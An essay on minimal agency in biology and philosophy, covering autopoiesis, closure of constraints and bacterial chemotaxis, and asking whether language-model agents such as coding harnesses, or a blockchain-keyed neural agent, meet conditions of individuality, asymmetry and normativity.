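# Minimal agency in biology and cognitive science as a standard for AI agents

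## What minimal agency is and why AI agents raise the question

Minimal agency is the least a system must have or do to count as an agent, without assuming that it thinks, uses language or is conscious. Biologists, cognitive scientists and philosophers who study it usually take a bacterium as their example. The question now comes up for machines because software companies market programs built on language models as "agents", and it is unclear how much they mean by the word.

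Three cases show the range. A thermostat has a temperature sensor, a switch and a set point, and it turns on the heating when the room gets colder than the set point. A bacterium swims towards sugar by sensing whether the concentration is rising or falling and changing the rotation of its flagella accordingly, and it lives on the sugar it reaches. A language-model agent can repair software. Such an agent is a language model that a surrounding program, the scaffold, runs repeatedly, giving it tools, memory and the results of its own actions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to fix a bug in the login module. The agent may then open the relevant files and run the project's tests to find the failure. It changes the code, repeats the tests, fixes an error reported by a style checker and tests once more before submitting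 the change.

A thermostat, a bacterium and a coding agent all count as agents under a common kind of definition. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about ten existing definitions and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because it runs once and its output does not normally change its later input. A thermostat passes, as Franklin and Graesser acknowledge, and so does a bacterium. They allow the agenda to consist of goals that someone else designed in, so a coding agent also passes, since its edits to the code change the next test report.

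Only stronger definitions of agency require an agent's goals to be its own. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, requires only that one can view something as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Franklin and Graesser point out that if any input counts as perception and any output counts as action, every program is an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses perception, action and goals as its working requirements and treats all living organisms as agents, but it accepts any goals for any agent.

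### The thermostat as a test case

Everyone agrees on how a thermostat works, so a disagreement about whether it is an agent must be about what "agent" means. *Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses a remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a thing's behaviour by attributing aims to it. The thermostat can be described as a device (if the temperature is below the command, start heating) or as an agent (make sure the temperature stays close to the command), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the device description is better, because Newtonian physics predicts the stone's path better than attributing to it a wish to reach the ground.

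*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions came to have different consequences and it learned of the change. A thermostat already on the wall is not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt when someone alters the heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the altered heater. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a stricter minimum, which includes some appraisal of what matters in a situation. A thermostat only compares the current temperature with a set point, so the paper classes it as a "delegated system" and not an agent of any kind.

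### Why start from the simplest case

Philosophers of action have mostly started with human intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces the standard conception to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this conception, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still your action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that beliefs, desires and intentions cause the movement in the right way, not through some freak chain of events. On this theory, an agent is a being whose mental states can cause its movements in this way.

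That theory looks too demanding for simple organisms. Davidson himself thought that beliefs and desires require language, which would exclude cats as well as bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that the standard theory can be read as an account of intentional agency only, which allows for more basic kinds. But this reading doesn't explain what those kinds are. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) attributes the problem to taking intentional action as the model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary.

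Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start with the simplest embodied behaviour so that they can work upwards without first settling what a representation, an intention or a mind is. They also complain that projects to make machines rational, emotional or conscious assume there is already an agent to have these properties. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, add another reason, which is that minds arose in nature from the evolution of agency, not from chess playing. On their view, granting that a machine is an agent therefore places it on a path towards having a mind.

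According to a John Templeton Foundation report on biological agency (2023), the predominant tendency in modern biology is to deny that there is any need to invoke agency for cells and bacteria. The search for minimal agency is thus a minority programme even within biology, which has no agreed definition of an agent that others can simply adopt.

### Three conditions and five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues list eight earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and object that most of them use words such as "action", "goal" and "sensing", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. Each part of this idea gives a condition for agency.

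The first is individuality, meaning that the system separates itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane. This part of the theory comes from work on autopoiesis, an organization of processes that continually produces the components and boundary it needs to exist.

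Interactional asymmetry means that the system, and not only its environment, modulates how the two interact. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this asymmetry by energy, with the agent being whichever side powers the interaction. They rejected this definition because a gliding bird is an agent even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence also failed, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way, and gravity dominates both events. The difference is that the diver started the fall with their own muscle movements at the edge.

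The third condition, normativity, requires that the system's activity can succeed or fail by standards that arise from the system itself. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to find food. This is a failure for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks, because without food its organization falls apart.

Together, the three conditions define an agent as a network of mutually dependent processes that regulates its exchange with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Each process would run down in isolation. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the conditions are each necessary and jointly sufficient, and they illustrate the claim with five cases.

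| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium performing metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

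The gas meets none of the three conditions, since only the container gives it limits. The cell in passive osmosis produces its own membrane but fails the asymmetry condition. Osmosis may benefit the cell, for instance by balancing its sugar concentration, but it is a purely physical process that the cell's organization does not steer. The tremor fails the normativity condition because the movements, though they come from the person's body, are not subject to any norm that the body generates. The kitten fails the asymmetry condition because its mother drives the interaction, even though the warming satisfies the kitten's own norm of keeping its body temperature within viable limits. The bacterium's chemotaxis, its movement along a chemical gradient, meets all three conditions, because the bacterium powers and regulates the movement itself and the regulation is tied to the processes that keep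 it alive.

These verdicts apply to interactions, not to creatures. Under the full definition, a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment, so the person with the tremor may well be an agent when reaching for a cup, and the kitten when it crawls towards its mother. On this account, the question "is this thing an agent?" is incomplete unless it specifies the coupling.

The table has no case that fails on individuality alone, because in the theory the other two conditions depend on individuality. It also contains no artefacts, but the text discusses them. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents because their parts hold together mechanically and the whole performs well by the designer's criteria, and they accept neither as individuality. They also say that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as an externally fixed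 function to optimize, should not serve as a model of agency. A thermostat would fail at least two of the conditions, since it does not produce or repair itself and the occupants of the house choose its set point. Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the mutually dependent processes could also be patterns of neural activity, habits or social practices.

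The three argue from intuition that the definition's conditions are sufficient for agency, writing that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets them and is not an agent. Their five examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate this claim more than they test it. The three also concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as modulation of an interaction and what to treat as ordinary interaction. Researchers still use the conditions. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies them to an autonomous program on a public blockchain. The program approaches normativity only through an economic precondition.

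### Rival accounts

The 2009 definition is one of several self-maintenance accounts, on which an agent acts to keep itself going. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman offers a related definition that tentatively requires self-reproduction and at least one thermodynamic work cycle. On learning-based accounts, agency depends on what an individual has experienced and learned. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) therefore exclude single-celled organisms, whose reactions to things like light, they suggest, depend entirely on the dispositions of their kind. On scale-free accounts, goal-directedness occurs in degrees at every level of organization, from molecular networks to societies. On observer-relative accounts, such as the one in *Agents and Devices*, agency depends on whether attributing goals to a system is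 a good way for someone to describe it.

So there is disagreement even about whether a bacterium is an agent. An account based on individual learning can exclude bacteria and still allow for machine agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take this position, judging that current language models are not yet agents but contain elements of a way to build one.

### How a language model becomes an "agent"

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters start out random. During training, a program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and has the model predict the next token. Barandiaran and Almendros use the example "Elephants don't play", where the right continuation is "chess" and an untrained model might rate "purple" highest. An algorithm then calculates how each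 parameter would have to change to reduce the error, and shifts it slightly in that direction. Training on about 300 billion tokens in this way enabled GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to continue almost any text plausibly.

Further training shapes how the model continues a text. Developers first give it pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as an article and its summary. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or a second model rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers may reward single steps of reasoning or compare several attempts at the same problem. At every stage, the standard for a good answer comes from outside the model. After training, processing a text does not change the model's parameters. The model "remembers" a conversation only because the program around it feeds the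 whole text back in each time. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) observes that a language model by itself has no interface with the world, whereas a thermostat has a sensor and a switch.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls the scaffold around a model a harness and describes its core as a loop. The harness puts the user's request into a set of written instructions and passes them to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is text that requests an operation such as running the tests. The harness carries out the operation, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. ByteByteGo describes the model as doing the reasoning at each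 step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done. Barandiaran and Almendros list other common additions: memory stored outside the model, prompts to write a plan first, prompts to check the previous output, and several agents working on one task.

A loop of this kind is enough for Franklin and Graesser but not for Barandiaran and Almendros, who apply the 2009 conditions to language models. They find that a model fails on individuality because it is not the product of its own activity and is not even affected by it. It also fails on normativity, since it generates no goals of its own, and partly on asymmetry, since it is not the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. These findings don't depend on how well the model performs, so a more capable model would not by itself change them. A scaffold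 might change the finding on asymmetry, because the scaffold and the model keep the interaction going without further prompting between the user's request and the finished repair. But it also makes individuality harder to assess. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness is not bound to one language model. A developer can exchange the model and keep the harness, and it is then not obvious whether the candidate for agency is the model, the harness or the two together.

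## Self-production and what counts as an individual

Choosing between the model, the harness and the pair requires a rule for where a system begins and ends. Under the individuality condition, a system's own activity creates its boundaries. Biologists developed this idea for the living cell, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

### How a cell makes itself

A bacterium takes in sugar and other nutrients through its membrane. Enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, turn the nutrients into building materials, including new enzymes and fatty molecules called lipids. The lipids join the membrane and replace those that have broken down. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their products close enough together for the reactions to continue. It also shields them from disruptive outside influences and regulates the exchange of nutrients and waste, according to *An Investigation into the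 Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020). If the membrane tears and doesn't close, the contents drift apart, the reactions slow down and the cell makes no more lipids to mend the tear.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organization autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-producing". Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and destroy components, where the components do two things:

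1. They continuously regenerate the network that produces them.
2. They make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain where they exist.

In the bacterium, the enzymes do most of the first job and the membrane most of the second. The definition doesn't mention particular molecules, so a system without DNA or protein could satisfy it. It doesn't mention reproduction either. Varela argues that only something that is already a unit can reproduce, so reproduction cannot be part of what makes it one. Kauffman's definition of an agent is stricter on this point, since it tentatively requires self-reproduction.

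The contrasting term is allopoiesis, which the Encyclopaedia Autopoietica applies to systems whose operation results in something other than the maintenance of their own organization. A car factory is allopoietic because it produces cars, while other firms supply its robots and builders repair its roof.

### The 1974 simulation

Could something simpler than a bacterium be autopoietic? Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented a computer model as "a minimal case satisfying the conditions for autopoietic organization". Particles move at random on a two-dimensional grid. Most are substrate (S) and a few are catalysts (K). Three reactions can occur:

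- K + 2S → K + L: near a catalyst, two substrate particles combine into a link (L).
- Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁: links bond into chains.
- L → 2S: a link decays back into substrate.

Substrate passes easily through a chain of links, but single links rarely do and catalysts never do. In Varela's description, a chain eventually closes into a loop with a catalyst inside. The catalyst keeps making links from the substrate that drifts in, and most of these links stay inside. When part of the loop decays, free links fill the gap. There is no rule for forming or repairing a loop.

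More than twenty years later, an attempt to rebuild the model revealed significant discrepancies between the algorithm described in the 1974 paper and the results the paper printed (McMullin 1997, *Computational Autopoiesis*). McMullin and Varela (1997) found the cause in the unpublished source code of an early version. That code contained a rule the paper never mentioned, "chain-based bond inhibition", which stops free links from bonding while they are next to an existing chain. Without it, links inside the loop bond to each other and are no longer free to plug holes. McMullin and Varela's new program included the rule and produced loops that formed spontaneously and persisted. The central finding therefore holds, but self-repair depends on a more specific choice of rules than the 1974 paper indicated.

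The model also falls short of the definition in one respect, because none of its reactions produces a catalyst, and catalysts never decay. The loop makes and mends its own boundary, but the programmer supplies the catalyst that drives the process. In a bacterium, the network produces the enzymes too. Whether a simulated membrane could ever count as a real one is a separate dispute, but Varela himself wrote that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution" of life, and he placed more hope in chemistry. Pier Luigi Luisi's group had made reverse micelles, tiny droplets of water coated in soap-like molecules, in which a reaction inside the droplet produced more of the coating.

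### Closure of constraints

Autopoiesis describes a circle of production, but many circular processes are not alive. A runaway chain reaction feeds itself, and Battle cites a chemical explosion as a reaction network that isn't alive. In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio in an article, and Mossio and Alvaro Moreno in a book, tried to state more precisely what kind of circle a cell is. They distinguish the processes in a cell, such as reactions and flows, from the structures that channel them, which they call constraints.

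A structure C is a constraint on a process P at a timescale τ if P would run differently without C and P leaves the relevant features of C unchanged over τ. For example, a pipe is a constraint on the flow of water through it, but the water is not a constraint here because the flow carries it away.

One constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. A pipe and the water pump it serves do not form a closed set, because neither produces or repairs the other.

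An enzyme E and a membrane M can form such a set. E speeds up the conversion of a nutrient into lipid. A single reaction takes a fraction of a second and leaves E unchanged, so E is a constraint on the reaction. M is a constraint on diffusion because it holds the cell's contents together and molecules that bump into it don't alter it. Over hours or days, though, E loses its shape and M loses lipids. New lipids come from the reaction that E speeds up, so M depends on E. New copies of E come from protein synthesis, which needs its ingredients at concentrations that only M maintains, so E depends on M. A real cell has many more constraints that depend on one another in this way, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. The nutrient is not a constraint, because the reaction uses it up. A cell can therefore be closed in its organization while matter and energy constantly pass through it.

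A candle flame also helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, the vapour burns, and the rising hot gas pulls in fresh air. But the flame makes neither the wick nor the wax, and it consumes both. The only structure it maintains is the pattern of its own flow. In a hurricane, moist air rises, releases heat as its water condenses and draws in more moist air, but the storm doesn't make the warm sea that supplies it. Each has one large self-sustaining pattern, whereas a cell has many distinct parts that rebuild one another. Varela makes the related point that describing a cell only in terms of matter and energy misses its "material circuitry", since in those terms a cell and a storm look much alike.

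The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure is too liberal because it fits many simple systems that nobody would call alive. One could, for example, divide a hurricane into an inflow near the sea surface and a wall of rising air, the eyewall, and say that each depends on the other. A defender can answer that these are parts of a single flow, not structures that the flow leaves unchanged. That answer isn't decisive, because the eyewall's shape outlasts the air passing through it, much as a membrane's shape outlasts its lipids. Montévil and Mossio call their description of closure "very general and schematic" and offer it as a basis for modeling particular organisms. It is more useful for showing what holds a cell together than for deciding exactly which systems are alive.

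*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes another way to exclude flames and hurricanes, from the biologist Howard Pattee. Pattee holds that an autonomous system has to select between alternatives, whereas a flame only passes through a sequence of states that physical law determines. Tomczyk notes that this criterion presupposes a kind of causation beyond law-governed dynamics. Closure of constraints doesn't require that assumption.

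### Does the regress argument work?

Even if a cell draws its own boundary, it doesn't follow that every agent must. Barandiaran and colleagues support the broader claim with the regress of observers: if each individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end, so there must be some individuals that nobody picked out.

Barandiaran and colleagues draw the background to this argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas observed that people give an artefact its identity, which they can do only because they already have their own. He wrote that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

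The regress argument shows that some systems must define their own identity, but not that every agent must. If a person decides which parts belong to a robot, the regress stops at the person, whose body maintains itself. Excluding the robot requires a further premise, that an agent must define its own identity. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this premise because they think a system defines itself partly through its actions, so a thing whose boundary is set by someone else has no actions of its own. That may be right, but the regress argument does not prove it.

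A unit can also hold together without self-production or an observer, as when nuclear forces bind an atomic nucleus or gravity binds a planetary system. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that, without an observer's criterion, it remains unclear what belongs to a planetary system, or to a clock "as a clock". The reply is weaker for the nucleus, but it works well for the clock, since only the clock's use for telling time explains why the hands belong to it and the dust inside doesn't.

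A third difficulty concerns the cell itself. Tomczyk remarks that researchers in this tradition do not regard autonomy as completely independent of the observer. Closure of constraints depends partly on the observer because the researcher chooses the timescale and how finely to divide the system. Human digestion depends partly on gut bacteria, and the bacteria depend on the gut, so some choices place the bacteria inside the individual and others place them outside. Still, the researcher has less freedom here than with the desk and lamp of a "workplace", where no experiment could show whether the lamp belongs. Once the timescale and the parts are fixed, an experiment can show whether the enzyme depends on the membrane.

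There is still a difference between boundaries that observers find and boundaries that they stipulate. This makes individuality worth testing for in machines, although it does not establish that an agent must be an individual. A machine is not disqualified by having a maker. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent may depend heavily on other agents for its origin and development, as a kitten depends on its mother. The test is whether the system takes part in maintaining itself once it exists.

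### What would the individual be in a language model?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024 preprint, published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2025) conclude that a language model fails this test because people and tools outside the model create and maintain it, and others set up the environment it operates in. They also find it hard to say what "the system" is. In GPT, they distinguish the input, which the program converts into a matrix of numbers, from the blocks of operations that transform this matrix. The underlying hardware works the same way whatever it is computing.

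Like the 2009 definition, their verdict allows for individuals made of habits, so it doesn't rest on the absence of a metabolism. A habit shapes what a person does, and doing it strengthens the habit, so a set of habits can sustain itself through practice. A language model could in principle have something comparable. The question is then which part of the technology would have it. Their three layers are not the only candidates, and five come up when people talk about a particular AI system as one thing.

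| Candidate | What sets its limits | What keeps it in existence | Does its own activity renew it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights (the model's parameters) | The file that the developer saved | Storage and backup copies | No, use leaves them unchanged |
| One running instance | The operator's server software | Electricity and the operator's decision to keep it running | No |
| A conversation | The user and the chat program | Storage of the text | In part, since each reply extends the text |
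| The scaffold with its memory | The developer's choice of tools and files | The developer's code, storage and access to a model | In part, since it rewrites its memory |
| The data centre | Walls and property rights | Staff, electricity and spare parts | No, computing does not repair the machines |

The weights are the most natural candidate for the individual, because they distinguish one model from another. They clearly meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint, since they channel every computation and no computation alters them. But they don't depend on anything the computation does. They would also be an odd kind of individual, because an operator can load the same file on a thousand machines, and nothing in the file determines whether the result is one individual or a thousand.

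Counting running instances would give a definite number of individuals, but an instance does not correspond to anything a user would recognize. A server can process many conversations at once, and a conversation can move to another server between two messages. Dorin (1996) made the more general point in *Computer Based Life* that a program's unity is logical rather than physical, and that the program is distinct from the computer that runs it. A cell has no such separation, because its processes produce the molecules that carry them out.

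The conversation is a better candidate for a self-producing individual in one respect, because its text is the only thing that the model's activity builds up and that shapes the model's later activity. The program feeds this text back into the model each time the model runs. But the user writes some of the text, and the text does not help produce the model that continues it.

A scaffold with memory has the strongest claim to self-production. Barandiaran and Almendros describe systems that rewrite and organize summaries of earlier text so that the model can keep to a task. Suppose a coding agent ends each session by noting which approaches failed, and reads the note at the start of the next. The note affects what the agent does, which in turn changes the note. This resembles a habit, but closure is missing in two places. First, the weights that help produce the note do not depend on it. Second,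 the file would remain on the disk if the agent never ran again, whereas a living system decays unless it keeps working, a condition that theorists call precariousness. Developers also set the agent's boundary. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, tools define the "bodies" of these agents, so a developer who connects a web browser changes where the agent ends.

The data centre decays as its disks and processors wear out, but technicians replace them regardless of which text a model produces. One could count the technicians as part of the system, along with the customers whose payments for the model's answers buy the spare parts. Tomczyk argues that groups and combinations of people and machines can satisfy all three conditions for agency because of the living people in them, even if the wholes are not alive. On that view, there may well be an individual here, namely a company that has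 the language model as one of its parts.

Training complicates the claim that a model's activity never affects it. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers determine how the training program changes its weights. But the program changes them to improve a score, and nothing in the process works to keep the model in existence. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Barandiaran and Almendros mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 chains of reasoning with a large model to train smaller ones. This process is further from self-production than reinforcement learning is, and counts as allopoietic, because the large model's activity helps to produce different models, from examples that the developers chose.

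### A cryptographic key in place of a membrane

If a software agent does not make its own boundary, perhaps engineers can build one that does not depend on anyone's continuing choice. Keisuke Suzuki attempts this in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* because nobody can hold an agent that handles money accountable if a copy or an impostor can assume its identity. Existing systems usually attach the identity to a wrapper around the agent, such as a registered profile, so someone could replace the neural network inside without changing the identity.

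Suzuki's agent is a small neural network with 416 weights, not a language model. It has a private key, a secret number that allows its holder to sign messages. A standard function calculates all the weights from this key, and nobody trains them afterwards. At registration, the agent's host computer posts a fingerprint of the weights on a test version of the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The host also posts a proof that the weights follow from the key, without revealing the key. At every later step, the host must prove that the network used weights matching the fingerprint, and must sign the result. If either check fails, the ledger rejects the step.

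The agent ran for 2.36 days. The host restarted it twice, and none of its steps were refused. When Suzuki substituted other weights, the ledger rejected them. Two agents with the same key behaved identically, unlike agents with different keys.

In an extension, each step costs the agent money, which Suzuki calls a "metabolic" cost. Over 168 steps, the agent's balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000 units, exactly 10,000 a step. The ledger blocks further steps once the balance reaches 10,000,000, and it did so when Suzuki drained another agent's account. However, the operator supplied the money, which has no value outside the test network, and the agent earns nothing.

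Unlike a profile or a file name, the ledger excludes foreign weights automatically, a little as a membrane excludes foreign molecules, and since August 2026 not even Suzuki can change the rules by which it does so. But the agent does not produce itself, because its weights come from the key and nothing it does produces or repairs the key. The host computer stores the key and carries out the computation, so the computer's operator can halt the agent or take it over. Two agents with the same key are identical, and an agent can be distinguished from its copy only because the ledger accepts a single sequence of steps for each key. Suzuki accepts this limit and claims individuality only in the sense of being identifiable and persisting under a key. In Jonas's terms, the agent's identity is still on loan, although the arrangement that gives it that identity is very hard to break.

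A bacterium constantly exchanges its material but remains the same individual because its organization rebuilds itself. Suzuki's basic agent, whose identity the key secures, instead stays the same because its weights never change. One extension allows new weights, but the host must calculate them and prove their connection to the key before the ledger will accept them.

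## Norms that arise from an organism's own survival

A bacterium is precarious because its parts decay unless it keeps renewing them. It can renew them only while it has food, a bearable temperature and surroundings that are not too acidic, so its activity can fail to keep it alive. A stone lasts without doing anything, so it has no activity that could fail in this way.

Barandiaran and colleagues derive the normativity condition from precariousness. They argue that, whatever an organism is doing, there is something it ought to do to go on existing. They quote Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

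### Viability and adaptivity

A system's viability region is the set of states in which its organization can continue. A bacterium's state includes its temperature, acidity and energy reserves, among other variables. The cell lives while its state stays inside the viability region, and if the state leaves the region, the processes that produce the cell break down. The region depends on the system's organization. For example, oxygen keeps some bacteria alive and kills others. In this sense, the system rather than an observer determines which conditions are good or bad for it.

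Ezequiel Di Paolo works in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grounds mind and agency in how living bodies maintain themselves and act in the world. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he argued that autopoiesis, a system's production of itself, is too weak on its own to ground norms of behaviour. Suppose that two cells each have enough energy for another hour, and that one is drifting into water with more nutrients and the other into water with fewer. Both are equally autopoietic, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes existing from disintegrating, but doesn't make some states better than others while the system exists.

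Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and to act before reaching them. If d is the distance from x to the boundary of V, an adaptive system changes its behaviour when d is small and shrinking, so that d stops shrinking. The second cell would be adaptive if it registered its falling supplies and swam elsewhere. Di Paolo describes an action as beginning when the system senses a negative tendency and ending when the system has reversed it and switches the response off.

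Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call additions of this kind extensions of autopoietic theory, "perhaps even departures" from it. Barrett, who examines the enactive school's turn towards norms, describes the original framework as "purely proscriptive", meaning that it ruled out whatever destroys the system and did not address anything else. Barrett grants that adaptivity clarifies how self-production is linked to making sense of the surroundings, but argues that the nature of value remains ambiguous.

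Barandiaran and Moreno argue in *Adaptivity* (2008) that a basic metabolism may be enough to ground norms, but that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem whose workings are partly decoupled from the rest of the cell. The best-known candidate is the subsystem that steers *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium.

### How *E. coli* steers

*E. coli* has two ways of moving. When its flagella rotate counter-clockwise, it swims in a roughly straight line, called a run. When they rotate clockwise, it tumbles and then points in a more or less random direction. In uniform surroundings, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell cannot choose a direction, but it can make runs longer when conditions are improving.

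To do this, the bacterium uses receptors, proteins that reach through the membrane. They control an enzyme inside the cell, CheA, which activates a small messenger protein, CheY. Active CheY drifts to the flagellar motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes the cell to tumble. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, the amount of active CheY falls, and the cell tumbles less often. This takes a fraction of a second.

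A slower process then cancels the effect. Over several seconds, other enzymes attach small chemical groups called methyl groups to the receptors, which returns CheA to its usual activity even though the attractant is still there. The number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration and so works as a short memory. In effect, the cell compares the average concentration over the last second with the average over roughly the three seconds before that. If the more recent average is higher, the cell delays its next tumble.

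Since a bacterium swims about ten times its own length in a second, this comparison indicates whether its present direction is a good one. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it gives the cell no other information about space. The bacterium detects its surroundings as a series of rising and falling intensities, without places or distances.

Biologists call the resetting of the receptors "sensory adaptation". It keeps the receptors sensitive over a very wide range of concentrations. Sensory adaptation differs from Di Paolo's adaptivity, which concerns the distance to the limits of survival, because nothing in the comparison just described measures how close the cell is to starving.

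### A simulated cell steered by its metabolism

A cell could also steer by how well its metabolism is going. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, built a simulation to see how much behaviour this would give. Their simulated cell has no receptors. Its metabolism consists of essentially one reaction, in which a material resource M and an energy resource E become a catalyst C and a waste product W:

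M + E → C + W, with C speeding up the reaction.

C decays, so without both resources the metabolism runs down. The probability that the cell tumbles at any moment is proportional to the concentration of C. A badly fed cell therefore mostly runs, wandering at random, while a well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays in place.

In each run, Egbert and colleagues spread 100 such cells evenly over a square. When they placed a source of both resources in it, the cells gathered there. The further experiments are more telling:

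- When a second pair of resources was plentiful everywhere, the cells no longer gathered at the source of the first, because they were already well fed.
- With one food source in each of two corners, cells collected at both. Egbert and colleagues then added a chemical that made one food indigestible. The cells left that corner and stayed in the other.
- A substance that disrupted the metabolism acted as a repellent, although the cells had no means of detecting it as such.
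- One resource became attractive only to cells that had previously absorbed another chemical needed to digest it.
- Where two resources and a poison overlapped, the cells collected where the combined effect on their metabolism was good enough. They didn't collect at the peak of either resource.

A cell with a fixed attraction to one chemical, M, would keep swimming towards it even after M had become useless. Egbert and colleagues also imagine two compounds that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell whose behaviour depends on its metabolism would respond correctly the first time it met them together, whereas a cell that relies on receptors would need special machinery for the combination. In a related paper, *Behavioral metabolution*, the same three researchers describe the link between metabolism and behaviour as an "in-the-moment, intrinsic evaluation" of novel situations.

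Egbert and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept. They chose its constants by hand to show the phenomena they were interested in, and the cells use no energy to swim. Unlike the loop in the 1974 simulation, the cells don't make their own membranes.

A more important limitation is that the behaviour doesn't strictly require C to produce itself. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reaction without this feedback would have given much the same results. A system that merely measured some chemical product and stopped when there was plenty of it could therefore move like a creature acting on its own needs. To tell whether the norm is the system's own, one has to know what the product does for the system.

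### Attractants that are not food

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported evidence that real *E. coli* don't steer by their metabolism. According to Egbert and colleagues' summary, the bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not metabolize and ignored others they metabolized extensively. Some mutants could no longer swim towards certain attractants but could still metabolize them. Adler concluded that metabolizing an attractant was neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis. For decades afterwards, research concentrated on the path from receptor to motor.

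Later work complicated this picture. Adler had found that glycerol, a good food, did not attract *E. coli*, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues observed attraction to it at similar concentrations. Swimming towards oxygen was found to depend on using the oxygen. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, inedible chemicals that mimic attractive foods do not attract the bacteria, and blocking the metabolism of one food abolishes the attraction to that food only. Even *E. coli* cells that lack most of the usual signalling pathway can perform something like chemotaxis. One possible mechanism involves fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism that acts directly on the motor and makes tumbling more likely, much as C does in the model. As of 2010, no one had tested whether bacteria use it in this way.

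*E. coli* still swims towards things it can't eat. The bacterium seems to have at least two mechanisms, and one of them, the receptor pathway, responds to an inedible imitation of aspartate much as it does to aspartate. A cell that follows the imitation gains nothing. It is natural to call this a mistake, but doing so requires a norm. The swimming is a mistake only in relation to what the whole cell needs, because the receptor pathway worked normally and made the cell tumble less often as the concentration rose. The norm would then lie in the cell's viability, and the receptors would be a fallible guide to it.

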